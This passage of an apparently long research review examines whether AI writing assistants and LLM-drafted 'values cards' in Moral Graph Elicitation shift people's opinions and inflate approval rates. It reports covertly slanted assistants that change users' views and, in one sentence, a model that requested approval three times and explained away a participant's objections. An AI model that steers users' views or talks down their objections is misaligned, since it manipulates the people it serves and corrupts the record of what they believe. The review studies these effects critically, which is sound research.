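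After the writing task, everyone answered a survey that asked, among other things, whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35 percent said yes, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. Jakesch and colleagues express the shift as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. It was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both small effects.

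The effect on the texts was more than twice as large, at about 0.5. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but people's writing seems to have moved further toward the assistant's position than their opinions did. Writing a slanted sentence without believing it afterwards resembles an endorsement effect, while the shift in the survey is a suggestion effect. Looking only at the texts would have overestimated how far people's opinions had moved.

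Few people noticed the slant. Of the people whose view the assistant supported, 10 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those it contradicted. More than half of the people it contradicted still called the suggestions balanced, and only about 20 percent thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

The experiment lacks a record of people's opinions before the task, because Jakesch and colleagues worried that stating a view would make people feel committed to it. Instead, they asked at the end what people had thought beforehand, and found that the assistant had affected these recollections too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. If an interviewer shows someone a values card and asks whether they already thought this way, the card could also affect what they remember.

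### Opinions recorded weeks earlier

Several of the same researchers later filled the gap. For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, committing to their analysis in advance by preregistering it. Dolan (2026) describes both designs and interviews the lead author in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

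In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, which now ran on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a person typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while people who wrote alone did not.

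This rules out the possibility that the groups differed from the start. It also shows that stating a view weeks earlier did not protect people from being influenced. Describing the accident first did not protect the students in the crash experiments either. Recording an unaided statement immediately before the writing might protect people better, but this experiment did not test that.

In their first experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the assistant did more than supply arguments. They had 1,485 people write about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The assistant changed people's views more than the list did, which suggests that the arguments alone don't explain its effect. The researchers conclude that it worked partly by leading people to put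 its viewpoint into their own writing.

That conclusion is plausible, but the list and the assistant's suggestions differed in several ways. People saw the list once, before they started writing. The suggestions came one at a time, when the writer was looking for something to say, and fitted the sentence in progress. People may have paid more attention to them or remembered them better. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, makes the safer claim that the added information does not fully explain the influence.

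About 30 percent of people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This group was self-selected, but in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted less of its text. If the same happened here, the group included a larger share of people who disagreed with the model, so its average opinion should have been further from the model's, not closer.

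Dolan and Science News report that the shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. That is much less than a change from "no" to "yes" for one person, but it could change which side had a majority in a large group that all used the same model.

### Warnings before and after

The researchers expected people to resist the assistant if they knew about its bias, because similar warnings had helped against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some people about the bias before the writing task and told others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as senior author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

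A warning about the assistant's bias may fail because it gives people little to act on. Someone who knows that the assistant favours abolishing the death penalty still has to work out which of their own reasons came from the assistant and how much weight those reasons deserve. A good argument is also still good when it comes from a biased source. Someone who has just learned of a constitutional objection to the death penalty has no obvious reason to disregard it just because the assistant would not have mentioned the other side.

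Most people also saw no problem to correct. According to Science News, roughly three quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Each suggestion may well have been reasonable on its own, but the slant was in what the assistant left out, which is harder for a reader to notice than a false or extreme sentence.

### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own point

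Bhat and colleagues studied what happens between a suggestion and the finished text. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed each session to its writer, pausing at moments such as the arrival of a suggestion to ask what the person had been thinking.

The process usually began with "attention capture", in which a writer paused to think, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, and the writer started reading it instead. One writer said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Several said that judging a finished sentence took less effort than recalling an experience and building an argument from it. One writer tried to type fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

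Many of the writers then kept a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, without asking whether it was what they had meant to write. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others accepted sentences that merely did not contradict their argument, or took the polished prose as a sign of expertise. Two people came to trust the assistant so much that they began accepting sentences before they had finished reading them.

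Finally, the writers shortened the assistant's text, replaced words and added examples from their lives, but usually kept the idea. One person accepted a sentence about how social media connects people around the world, found it too generic, and then explained from personal experience why it was true. The text now used a real memory and a sincere explanation to support a point that the assistant had chosen.

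Suggestions sometimes influenced writers who rejected them. One writer disliked how favorable the suggestions were to social media and argued against their points, so they still affected what the essay was about. Three of the 19 found the suggestions mainly intrusive, including a trained writer who complained that they almost never fit the direction of the text.

### What the logs add

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 social media experiment, so their analysis helps explain that experiment's results but does not independently confirm them.

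On average, people with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. They had suggestions on screen for around 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated from the pauses of people who wrote alone that suggestions would have been visible to them for only 72 seconds. People with an assistant probably spent the extra time reading and judging its text, as the interviewees described.

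The researchers sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and global connections. When a person had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. In the text people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose that 10 percent of people write about loneliness without seeing a suggestion about it, which gives odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio of 3.97 raises the odds to 0.44, or about 31 percent of people, while a ratio of 1.65 raises them to 0.18, or about 15 percent. The larger ratio includes sentences copied from the assistant, which are already on the topic it suggested, so the smaller ratio is better evidence that people took up its ideas.

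But even the smaller ratio may be too high, because what people wrote also influenced the suggestions. The assistant continued their text, so someone who began a sentence about loneliness was likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues accept that their work is not strictly causal. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family.

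### Why would writing something change an opinion?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the shift in opinion. These differ in whether people have to write anything for their opinions to shift, whether they have to accept the model's words, and how long the shift should last.

| Explanation | Why the opinion moves | Who should move most |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | The person learns reasons they did not know | People who knew little about the issue |
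| Self-persuasion | People find arguments they have worked out or elaborated themselves more convincing | People who added their own reasons and examples |
| Self-perception | People without a firm view infer it from what they have written | People with weak views who wrote a slanted text |
| Saying-is-believing | People who shape a message for others later judge its subject in line with the message | People who adapted a slanted text to their readers |
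| Cognitive dissonance | People adjust their opinion to fit a text that conflicts with it | People who wrote something they disagreed with |
| Easier recall | The reasons on one side are fresher when the person answers | Anyone who has recently read the suggestions |

New arguments probably matter, but they cannot easily explain the difference between the assistant and the list. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant also affected people's writing from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues would have expected a gradual change if its arguments had been persuading people.

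The people who accepted no suggestions are a problem for any explanation that depends on accepted text, because they had no borrowed sentences from which to infer a view. Self-perception and self-persuasion could still apply to them if the suggestions led them to write more on one side in their own words, as the odds ratio of 1.65 suggests some people did. Dissonance seems less likely to be the main cause because it requires people to feel a conflict between the text and their opinion. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced, and they could reject any they disliked.

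Easier recall explains more of the results than the other explanations do. It can work without people accepting anything or noticing a slant, and a warning would not remove the reasons from memory. It also fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people answer survey questions from whichever considerations come to mind. However, people who had read the list should also have had its arguments fresh in mind, unless spending an hour on their own essay made them forget those arguments sooner than one might expect.

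The essays were short, though, and people had minutes rather than an hour to forget the list, so recall probably isn't the whole explanation.

A later survey could help separate these accounts. If the suggestions only made one side easier to recall, the shift should fade as other considerations come back to mind, but it should last longer if people had persuaded themselves. The choice-blindness experiments on political attitudes found lasting changes when people gave reasons for a swapped answer. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments with writing assistants were not designed to identify the mechanism, and they measured only short-term effects.

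### Describing oneself with a biased assistant

Describing what one cares about is more like introducing oneself than arguing about fracking. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a room-rental website. Everyone had one of three GPT-2 writing assistants, which the researchers had trained on sentences from real Airbnb profiles. One mostly suggested text about interests, one about work and one about hospitality. The researchers analysed 192 profiles.

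| Average number of words about | Assistant favouring interests | Assistant favouring work | Assistant favouring hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People wrote more than twice as much about their work when the assistant favoured it as when it favoured another subject. The differences for interests and work remained after the researchers accounted for how many of the assistant's words people had accepted. The effect on hospitality was weaker, perhaps because anyone writing to potential guests would mention it anyway.

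The assistant influenced whether people mentioned their jobs or their hobbies in a short text. Since a person has both, nobody had to write anything false. A values card has room for only a few attentional policies, so a model could distort it in the same way. The father might care about his son's obedience, curiosity and sense of achievement. If the model kept returning to achievement, every line of the card could be true and the card could still misrepresent what matters most to him. Asking him whether each line is accurate would not reveal this.

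The experiment has clear weaknesses. Every participant had an assistant, so the results show that the three versions led to different profiles but not how much any version changed what people would have written alone. The two researchers who coded the topics knew which assistant each person had used. About two thirds of the participants were aged 18 to 24. Poddar and colleagues suggest that writing a different profile could change how people see themselves, but they did not ask participants about this afterwards.

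### When nobody tells the model to take a side

An organiser would not normally instruct an interviewer to favour particular values, so the deliberately slanted assistants may exaggerate the risk. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested models with the opposite instruction. They gave 200 Americans three dilemmas, one at a time, that strangers had posted online. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. Participants wrote advice for each dilemma, then rated how much they resembled people with various values.

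For the second dilemma, 150 participants first chatted with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people reason without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The researchers grouped values into four kinds: openness to change (*OC*), self-enhancement (*SE*), which covers achievement and power, conservation (*CO*), which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence (*ST*), which covers concern for others. They subtracted each person's average rating across all the values, so that someone who rated everything highly would not seem to have different priorities. Their main measure was:

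Personal focus = (4*OC* + 3*SE*) / 7 − (5*CO* + 5*ST*) / 10

The numbers reflect how many questions measured each kind of value. A positive result means a person gives more weight to their own interests than to their relations with others.

After the chat, personal focus had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the group that read the fixed text (ratings ran from 1 to 6). The effect sizes were 0.37 for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT. Self-enhancement rose by about 0.55 points, which by the formula adds 3 × 0.55 / 7, or about 0.24, to personal focus, more than half of the shift. Participants' ratings for self-transcendence, which covers caring about others, changed little, but it ranked lower because other ratings had gone up.

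After the third dilemma, the chat groups no longer differed significantly from the group that had read the fixed text. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the shift was temporary. This is broadly right, but about a third of the gap closed because the comparison group had also moved towards personal focus, and the chat groups' value profiles still showed more than half of their earlier movement. It is therefore safer to say that the chat's extra effect disappeared than that everyone returned to where they had started.

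The cause is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier evidence that commercial models favour the values of Western, wealthy societies, which tend to emphasise autonomy and achievement. But the chats added nearly four minutes to the task, and people may shift in this direction whenever they think longer about a dilemma. The experiment had no group that talked to a human or spent the same time thinking alone. Differences in how much of the model's wording people reused in their advice did not explain who shifted, so the results give little support to explanations based on writing.

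For MGE, the timing of the shift matters more than its direction, because participants approve a card at the end of a chat, when the shift in this experiment was largest. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile of someone's values collected straight after talking to a model may partly reflect the conversation. Participants who rated a model more highly did not reliably shift more, so their ratings would not have revealed this influence.

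### Shifts that last and chats that change nothing

Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a bot told to change people's moral judgments affected those judgments for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect, which is the clearest null result among these experiments. Because the neutral chats were about unrelated matters, this result shows that talking to a chatbot does not by itself change moral judgments, but it does not show whether a neutral chat about the same moral question would change them.

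Changes in values can also last longer than the time between two dilemmas. In earlier research without language models, a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values still had a detectable effect four weeks later. In such exercises, people think of reasons for particular values. An MGE interview is not meant to change anyone's values, but it also focuses on one of them at length, so its effects could plausibly last longer than those of a chat about a stranger's job offer. Nobody seems to have followed up with MGE participants to find out.

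### What does not carry over to a values interview

A writing assistant interrupts people before they have worked out what to say, whereas an MGE participant writes an opening message with no model involved and answers questions before seeing a card. Attention capture therefore can't explain what is in the opening message, but it could occur later, when the model replies with a paraphrase or a question while the participant is still deciding what they mean. For example, a father who was about to explain why obedience matters might start considering whether he agrees that achievement matters.

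The model also starts with more of the person's own words when it drafts from a full interview. In the social media experiment, the assistant's suggestions supported its assigned side less often when it had to complete a sentence that someone had begun. The longer text of an interview should limit how far the draft can drift from the participant's views if their answers were specific, but the model has more freedom if they offered only slogans.

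People may also hold their values more firmly than their opinions about social media. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because few people had entrenched views on it. The later experiments also found shifts on the death penalty, so the effect extends to issues that people have already thought about. But agreeing a little more with one side of a policy question is different from coming to care about something new.

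Other differences could make an interview riskier. A card arrives as a complete text rather than a few words at a time. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) tested single-word suggestions, but it cites earlier evidence that paragraph-length suggestions may influence opinions more. Röttger and colleagues found that people leave most AI paragraphs unedited. The interviewer also asks people to explain themselves, so they may supply the personal reasons and memories that make a suggested idea feel like their own.

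An experiment on value statements could copy the design of the earlier ones, with interviewers that each lean towards a different consideration and a record of people's values from weeks beforehand. If the cards differed between interviewers but the statements people later made without the card did not, the main problem would be endorsement. If those statements also differed, there would be a suggestion effect too.

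## What does a high approval rate show?

A high approval rate shows that people are willing to accept the drafts. It is only good evidence that the drafts are faithful if people would have rejected unfaithful ones, and the MGE trial did not test this. The trial's figures are still worth examining closely because they concern value statements, which most research on suggestion and acquiescence does not.

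### What the MGE participants endorsed

The 500 Americans in the trial matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and 97 percent of them reached the point where the model wrote a card. Because the model keeps asking questions until it can write one, this completion rate mostly shows that people stayed in the chat.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, counting a 4 or 5 out of 5 on a survey at the end as agreement. The question they quote on this point is "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" The values people voted for came from other participants, so someone who was lukewarm about their own card could have answered 4 because they liked the others. The question is also easy to agree with. A father could truthfully say that "Inspiring Discipline" expresses something he cares about,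 even if he would never have mentioned it and cares more about obedience.

Klingefjord and colleagues compared participants whose opening replies were not ideological, slightly ideological or very ideological, because people who start with slogans might resent a process that turns them into something else. They found no correlation between how ideological the replies were and how well represented people felt, and they take this as a sign that the method is robust. But the three groups would also look alike if people approved almost any reasonable card, however the interview had gone.

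In its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute goes further and claims that people endorsed the cards as representing what they care about even more strongly than their own earlier answers. It gives no figures for this comparison. The claim is believable, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment also usually preferred the AI's version to their own. But the AI's version gave readers a less accurate impression of the writers, so a preference for the card would not show that it represents the person's values more faithfully.

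Klingefjord and colleagues also compared MGE with pol.is, a website where people submit short comments and vote on each other's. They ran two pol.is exercises with 300 Americans each. One repeated Collective Constitutional AI, using the question "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and 25 of the original starting comments. The other asked about the Christian girl considering an abortion and started with the first 25 opening replies from MGE. Participants rated MGE higher than pol.is on every question the researchers considered relevant.

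The abortion exercise is the more useful control because it kept the topic the same, but pol.is participants don't get an interview or a personal write-up. MGE's higher ratings could come from the accuracy of the cards, from 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer, or from having a personal write-up to judge. A group that had the full interview and then received someone else's card would show how much the card itself contributed.

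### Legitimacy and accuracy

Klingefjord and colleagues present these ratings mainly as evidence that the process is legitimate. They divide legitimacy into two parts. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe it collected input from an appropriate group and counted it appropriately. It has output legitimacy if, among other things, its results seem to be good compromises and people can verify them. When participants trust the process and feel that their cards express what they care about, this supports input legitimacy.

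For the second part, the researchers showed participants their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Eighty-nine percent agreed that their value's position was fair. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same 89% as the share who thought the whole result was fair, or as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. These are different claims, because someone can think the result is fair and still prefer their own value.

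If legitimacy only requires people to accept the result, their approval counts directly, and it hardly matters who supplied the words. But Klingefjord and colleagues also want each value to be attributable to a group of people who share it, and outsiders to be able to trace it back to what individuals said. A card full of the model's own ideas would meet neither requirement, however many people approved it.

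Acceptance may also be short-lived. The Meaning Alignment Institute points out that participants judged only the process and had not used a model trained on the results. It expects satisfaction to fall once the results have real consequences that some people dislike.

### Approving another participant's card

Many participants ended up with a card that the model had first written for someone else. Before a participant sees a new card, the software searches a pool of earlier cards for similar ones, comparing only the attentional policies. A language model then judges whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees the older card instead and says how well it represents what they care about. Otherwise the new card joins the pool, which starts empty.

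The trial ended with 85 different cards. About 485 people had reached a card, so if each submitted one, roughly 400 ended up with a card that originally came from someone else's interview. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95 percent of people felt their merged card represented them well, and believe adjustments could raise this to 99 percent.

The merged cards may have been equivalent, since the criteria for merging were strict. Two cards were merged only if people following either one would pay attention to exactly the same things, and if the people behind the cards would see any difference as an oversight. The values also remained varied after merging. In 60 of the chats, participants said that they had had or considered an abortion. These chats produced 20 distinct values, and the most common one appeared in only 22 percent of these chats.

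But the approval rate would also be high if people readily approve close substitutes. A language model, not the participants, judged whether two cards met the criteria. One criterion was that a person with one card would feel that the other fully captured what they care about. People who approved the older card confirmed the model's prediction that they would approve it, but they didn't confirm that the two cards meant the same thing. They also couldn't compare the older card with the one it replaced. If the software wrongly replaced a father's card about keeping one's word with "Inspiring Discipline", he would see only the replacement.

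An organiser could test this with cards that the software already produces. Half of the participants with a match would see their new card and half the older one. Others would see a near miss, which is a similar card that the language model had judged to express a different value. If 90 percent of people approved near misses, 95 percent approval of matches would mean very little.

### Votes for cards from other questions

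In an extra step, participants saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones they thought were wise to apply to their question. Votes were nearly equal for cards from their own question (38.2 percent) and from the other two (38.3 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues argue that if the cards were tied to their original questions, people would have selected only cards from their own question.

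The cards may carry over to other questions because they capture something important about advising people, or because their wording is general enough to suit almost any question. "Inspiring Discipline" came from a question about a ten-year-old's homework, but the card does not mention a child, a parent or a school.

How the software chose cards also helps explain the near tie. It took the 12 cards with the highest share of votes so far and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. So a card from another question usually appeared only if it resembled what the participant had already said. Cards that made sense only for the question about the Capitol riot were unlikely to be shown to a parent, who would probably have rejected them.

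These votes are some evidence against acquiescence, since participants passed over about 62 percent of the cards they saw. But it is easier to leave cards unselected in a list of six than to reject a single card at the end of a long chat. The 38 percent they selected is also not a false acceptance rate, because participants voted on which values were wise to apply, not which were their own. Someone can think it wise for ChatGPT to encourage a parent's curiosity without considering curiosity one of their own values.

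### How much can approval prove?

The answer depends on the false acceptance rate, the share of unfaithful drafts that people approve. Let *f* be the share of drafts that are faithful, *c* the share of faithful drafts that people approve, and *u* the false acceptance rate. The approval rate *R* is then:

*R* = *fc* + (1 − *f*)*u*

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in light of new evidence, tells us how likely an approved draft is to be faithful:

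P(faithful, given approval) = *fc* / *R*

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of drafts are faithful, and that people approve 95 percent of the faithful drafts and 80 percent of the unfaithful ones. The approval rate is then 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.665 + 0.240 = 0.905, or 90.5 percent. But the probability that an approved draft is faithful is 0.665 / 0.905 = 0.735, only slightly higher than the 0.70 for all drafts.

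Now suppose that people approve only 20 percent of unfaithful drafts. The approval rate falls to 0.665 + 0.060 = 0.725, but approval is now much better evidence that a draft is faithful, because an approved draft is faithful with probability 0.665 / 0.725 = 0.917.

Rearranging the first equation gives the share of cards that are faithful, *f* = (*R* − *u*) / (*c* − *u*). The table shows the results for MGE's 89.1 percent if we treat that figure as the approval rate for cards and again assume that people approve 95 percent of faithful ones.

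| Assumed false acceptance rate | Implied share of faithful drafts | Chance that an approved draft is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 98% |
| 50% | 87% | 93% |
| 80% | 61% | 65% |
| 88% | 16% | 17% |

The last row is an extreme case, and nothing in the trial suggests the cards were that poor. But the approval rate alone cannot rule it out, because the rate is 89.1 percent in every row. People in other fields often approve faulty drafts, including the physicians who checked AI replies to patients.

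Asking again after a "no" makes approval even less informative. Suppose the model shows the same card again to everyone who rejected it, and they are as likely to accept it as they were the first time. After this second round, people will have accepted 96 percent of the unfaithful cards and 99.75 percent of the faithful ones, and an accepted card is faithful with probability 0.708. This is only a rough guide, because people's second answers depend on their first. In the published interview, the model asked for approval three times without changing the card. If it had revised the card after the first objection, the final "yes" would have been better evidence.

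### The argument over member checking

Qualitative researchers faced this problem long before language models. Many use member checking, in which they show interviewees an interpretation of what they said and ask whether it is right. Its supporters argue that people know their own lives best and can correct a researcher's mistakes. Some also think interviewees deserve a say in how researchers portray them.

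Critics reply that an interviewee's agreement may be acquiescence. Disagreement can also mislead, because people may have changed their minds since the interview or may reject an accurate but unflattering interpretation.

With the illustrative numbers, both sides appear to be partly right. If people approve 80 percent of unfaithful drafts and 95 percent of faithful ones, a rejection is four times as likely when the draft is unfaithful (20 percent against 5), but an approval is only 1.19 times as likely when the draft is faithful (95 percent against 80). Member checking can therefore be a good way to find mistakes but a poor way to show that there are none. The model in the published interview misused it by explaining away the participant's objections, which were the most informative part of their response.

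Yun and colleagues studied how people judge an AI's account of their values. They treat the participants' judgments as evidence of how the account came across, and warn that a persuasive explanation can sway people whether or not it is accurate.

### Answers that should not have fitted

Yun and colleagues also tested their 20 participants with foils, texts that they knew were not based on the participant's own values. Each participant had chatted with an AI companion and filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read AI answers, written in the participant's voice, to five questions. One question was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and the participant had written the other three to vet potential friends.

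For each question, participants saw four unlabelled answers and rated them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The AI had based one answer on the chats, one on the questionnaire, one on random values and one on values opposite to the participant's.

| Basis of the AI's answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
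| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People did not accept everything an AI wrote in their name. They rated the foils lower on every kind of question, and they rejected the opposite answers most firmly on the questions they had written themselves. But the answers based on random values still averaged above 3, labelled "a little like me" on the scale. Some participants gave these answers middling ratings because they were nice or general, which is consistent with the Barnum effect. One participant gave a 6 to both the chat-based answer and its opposite, and explained that the two were not contradictory.

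We can't estimate the false acceptance rate for values cards from these ratings. Participants saw the four answers together, which makes a poor one easier to spot, whereas an MGE participant sees a single card. They also judged whether an answer sounded like them, so the ratings reflect style as well as values. The results do show that the choice of foil matters. An organiser who used only opposites would probably get a reassuringly low false acceptance rate. General, agreeable foils are a harder test and closer to the mistakes a model is likely to make.

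Yun and colleagues then had participants compare two charts of their values, one based on their questionnaire answers and the other on an AI's reading of their chats, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the questionnaire chart and five preferred the AI's. Some of the five had sensible reasons, such as having misread survey questions, so a person's own answers are not a perfect standard either.

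After learning which chart was which, participants could read the AI's reasoning. One man had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6, while the AI had rated it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. The AI wrote that he did not really think about it. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The researchers call this automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily.

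*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which discusses the same exercise, concludes that the AI reshaped how participants saw themselves. The exercise had 20 participants and no comparison group, so this conclusion is an interpretation rather than a measured effect. Still, judging a draft, even a wrong one, may change what a person believes about their values.

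### Testing approval with known errors

An organiser could measure the false acceptance rate by running the normal interview and then randomly assigning each participant to one of three cards. The first is a faithful draft, in which every item comes from something the participant said before the model did. The second is a faithful draft with one item replaced by a plausible one that the participant never mentioned. The third is a card drafted for someone else who answered the same question.

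The foil needs to match the faithful drafts in length, tone and detail. It should also be equally flattering, because people believed positive predictions much more readily in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*. Some foils will fit by accident, since two parents can care about the same thing. Independent readers could compare each foil with the participant's unaided statement and discard any that matched. This would miss foils that match values the participant holds but left out, so the measured rate would still be slightly too high.

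A standard formula gives the rough number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two approval rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If people approve 95 percent of faithful drafts and 80 percent of foils, *n* = 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225, or about 73 people per group. If they approve 90 percent of the drafts with one altered item, the difference from faithful drafts is only 5 percentage points, and *n* rises to about 432 per group.

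A trial as large as MGE's, with about 167 people in each group, could therefore easily detect the difference for foils and estimate a false acceptance rate near 80 percent to within about 6 percentage points. It would probably miss the smaller difference for a single altered item, although this is the error most like the "loyalty and blessing" on the published card. Testing all three groups for that smaller difference would take about 1,300 people.

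The organiser would have to tell participants about the altered cards and foils straight afterwards, and keep both out of the collective result. It would also be wise not to ask participants why a foil fits them before telling them it is a foil, because giving reasons for an altered answer strengthened its effect in the choice-blindness experiments.

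## What happens to a collective result when one model drafts for everyone?

When an organiser combines many people's value statements, most of the errors cancel out if they differ from person to person. But if one model drafts every statement and biases each one in the same direction, that bias remains in the result however many people take part.

### Why more participants don't help

Suppose a process places 500 parents on a scale from 0 (only obedience matters) to 100 (only understanding matters). Each draft misplaces its parent by a different amount, and these errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. If they are independent, the standard error of the average, which measures how far it typically falls from the truth, is:

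20 / √500 ≈ 0.9

Now suppose the model also moves every draft 3 points towards understanding. The average will be about 3 points too high, whether 500 people take part or five million. If the true average is 50, the organisers will get about 53. With 500 people, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.8 points, so their range of 51.2 to 54.8 excludes the true average. With 5,000 people, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points, which would make the organisers more confident in the wrong average.

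A parent is unlikely to notice a 3-point shift, because it is small compared with the ordinary errors in a draft. But if the true average were 49, the shift would turn a narrow preference for obedience into one for understanding.

A slant in values cards would appear in their content and wording rather than in numbers. The model might mention achievement slightly more often than obedience, or write "beliefs" where a person described religious practices. The slant could also affect some people more than others. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, for example, AI drafts narrowed the range of opinions that readers perceived.

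### From cards to a ranking

MGE links its cards in a moral graph rather than averaging them. Each link means that most voters considered one value wiser than another in a given context. GPT-4 plays a large part in determining which links are possible.

First, a prompt groups values that could be more or less wise versions of each other. GPT-4 then identifies what two values have in common, what the second clarifies about the first, and how the attentional policies change. It uses this to write a story about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other. Each participant reads three such stories, chosen for their similarity to the participant's own card, and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person became wiser.

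Klingefjord and colleagues print a story about moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator used to rely on routines but often felt "exhausted and uninspired". After a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator read eagerly for hours without needing discipline. A father could agree that the narrator became wiser and still doubt that curiosity will get his son to do his homework. He also doesn't see the opposite story, about someone with many passions who finished nothing until they learned discipline.

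The researchers write the stories to imply a gain in wisdom so that people will judge whether the second value clarifies or balances the first. A slant could enter through GPT-4's choice of pairs, the direction of each story or the appeal of its ending. People's tendency to agree would then favour the direction the model had chosen.

The votes can correct a slant, since a story creates a link only if a majority accepts it. But 500 people reading three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 links in the final graph. Klingefjord and colleagues count the graph's coherence in the method's favour, as it had only one small cycle (a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the last). This could mean that participants share a sense of what is wiser, or that one model chose consistent directions for the links and most people went along with them.

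PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, then picks the winning values. A value scores higher if it has links from values that themselves score highly. In a simple version with the usual settings, the score of a value *v* is:

score(*v*) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ score(*u*) / *L*(*u*)

The sum covers every value *u* with a link to *v*, and *L*(*u*) is the number of links out of *u*. Suppose three values with no incoming links each link only to discipline, which links only to curiosity. The three score 0.15 each, so discipline scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53, and curiosity scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60. A rival value about family life, with links from two other such values, scores only 0.405. Without the link from discipline, curiosity would score 0.15 and rank below the family value.

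One persuasive story can therefore pass the support that a value such as discipline has collected on to another value. Klingefjord and colleagues want support to pass between values this way, and compare it to following referrals to the best candidate for a job. In their trial, the value most common among women who had had or considered an abortion, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as they added more participants' links, but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. They take this as some evidence that the method brings expertise to the top. But the value could also have risen because GPT-4's stories tended to lead towards autonomy, and the published results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

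Training a model on the collective result could amplify a slant again, particularly if that model later interviews people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) demonstrated such a loop with judgements of faces, not values. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and chose "sad" 53 percent of the time, though the correct figure was 50 percent. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65 percent of the time. Among new participants who saw the network's answers, the rate of "sad" judgements rose from 49.9 percent to 61.4 percent by the last block of trials.

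The amplification depended on noise in the training answers. When the researchers trained the network on accurate answers with a 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on answers that were random apart from the same bias, it classified every group as sad. Cards with large individual errors and a small shared slant would resemble the noisy data, although a language model might learn from them differently.

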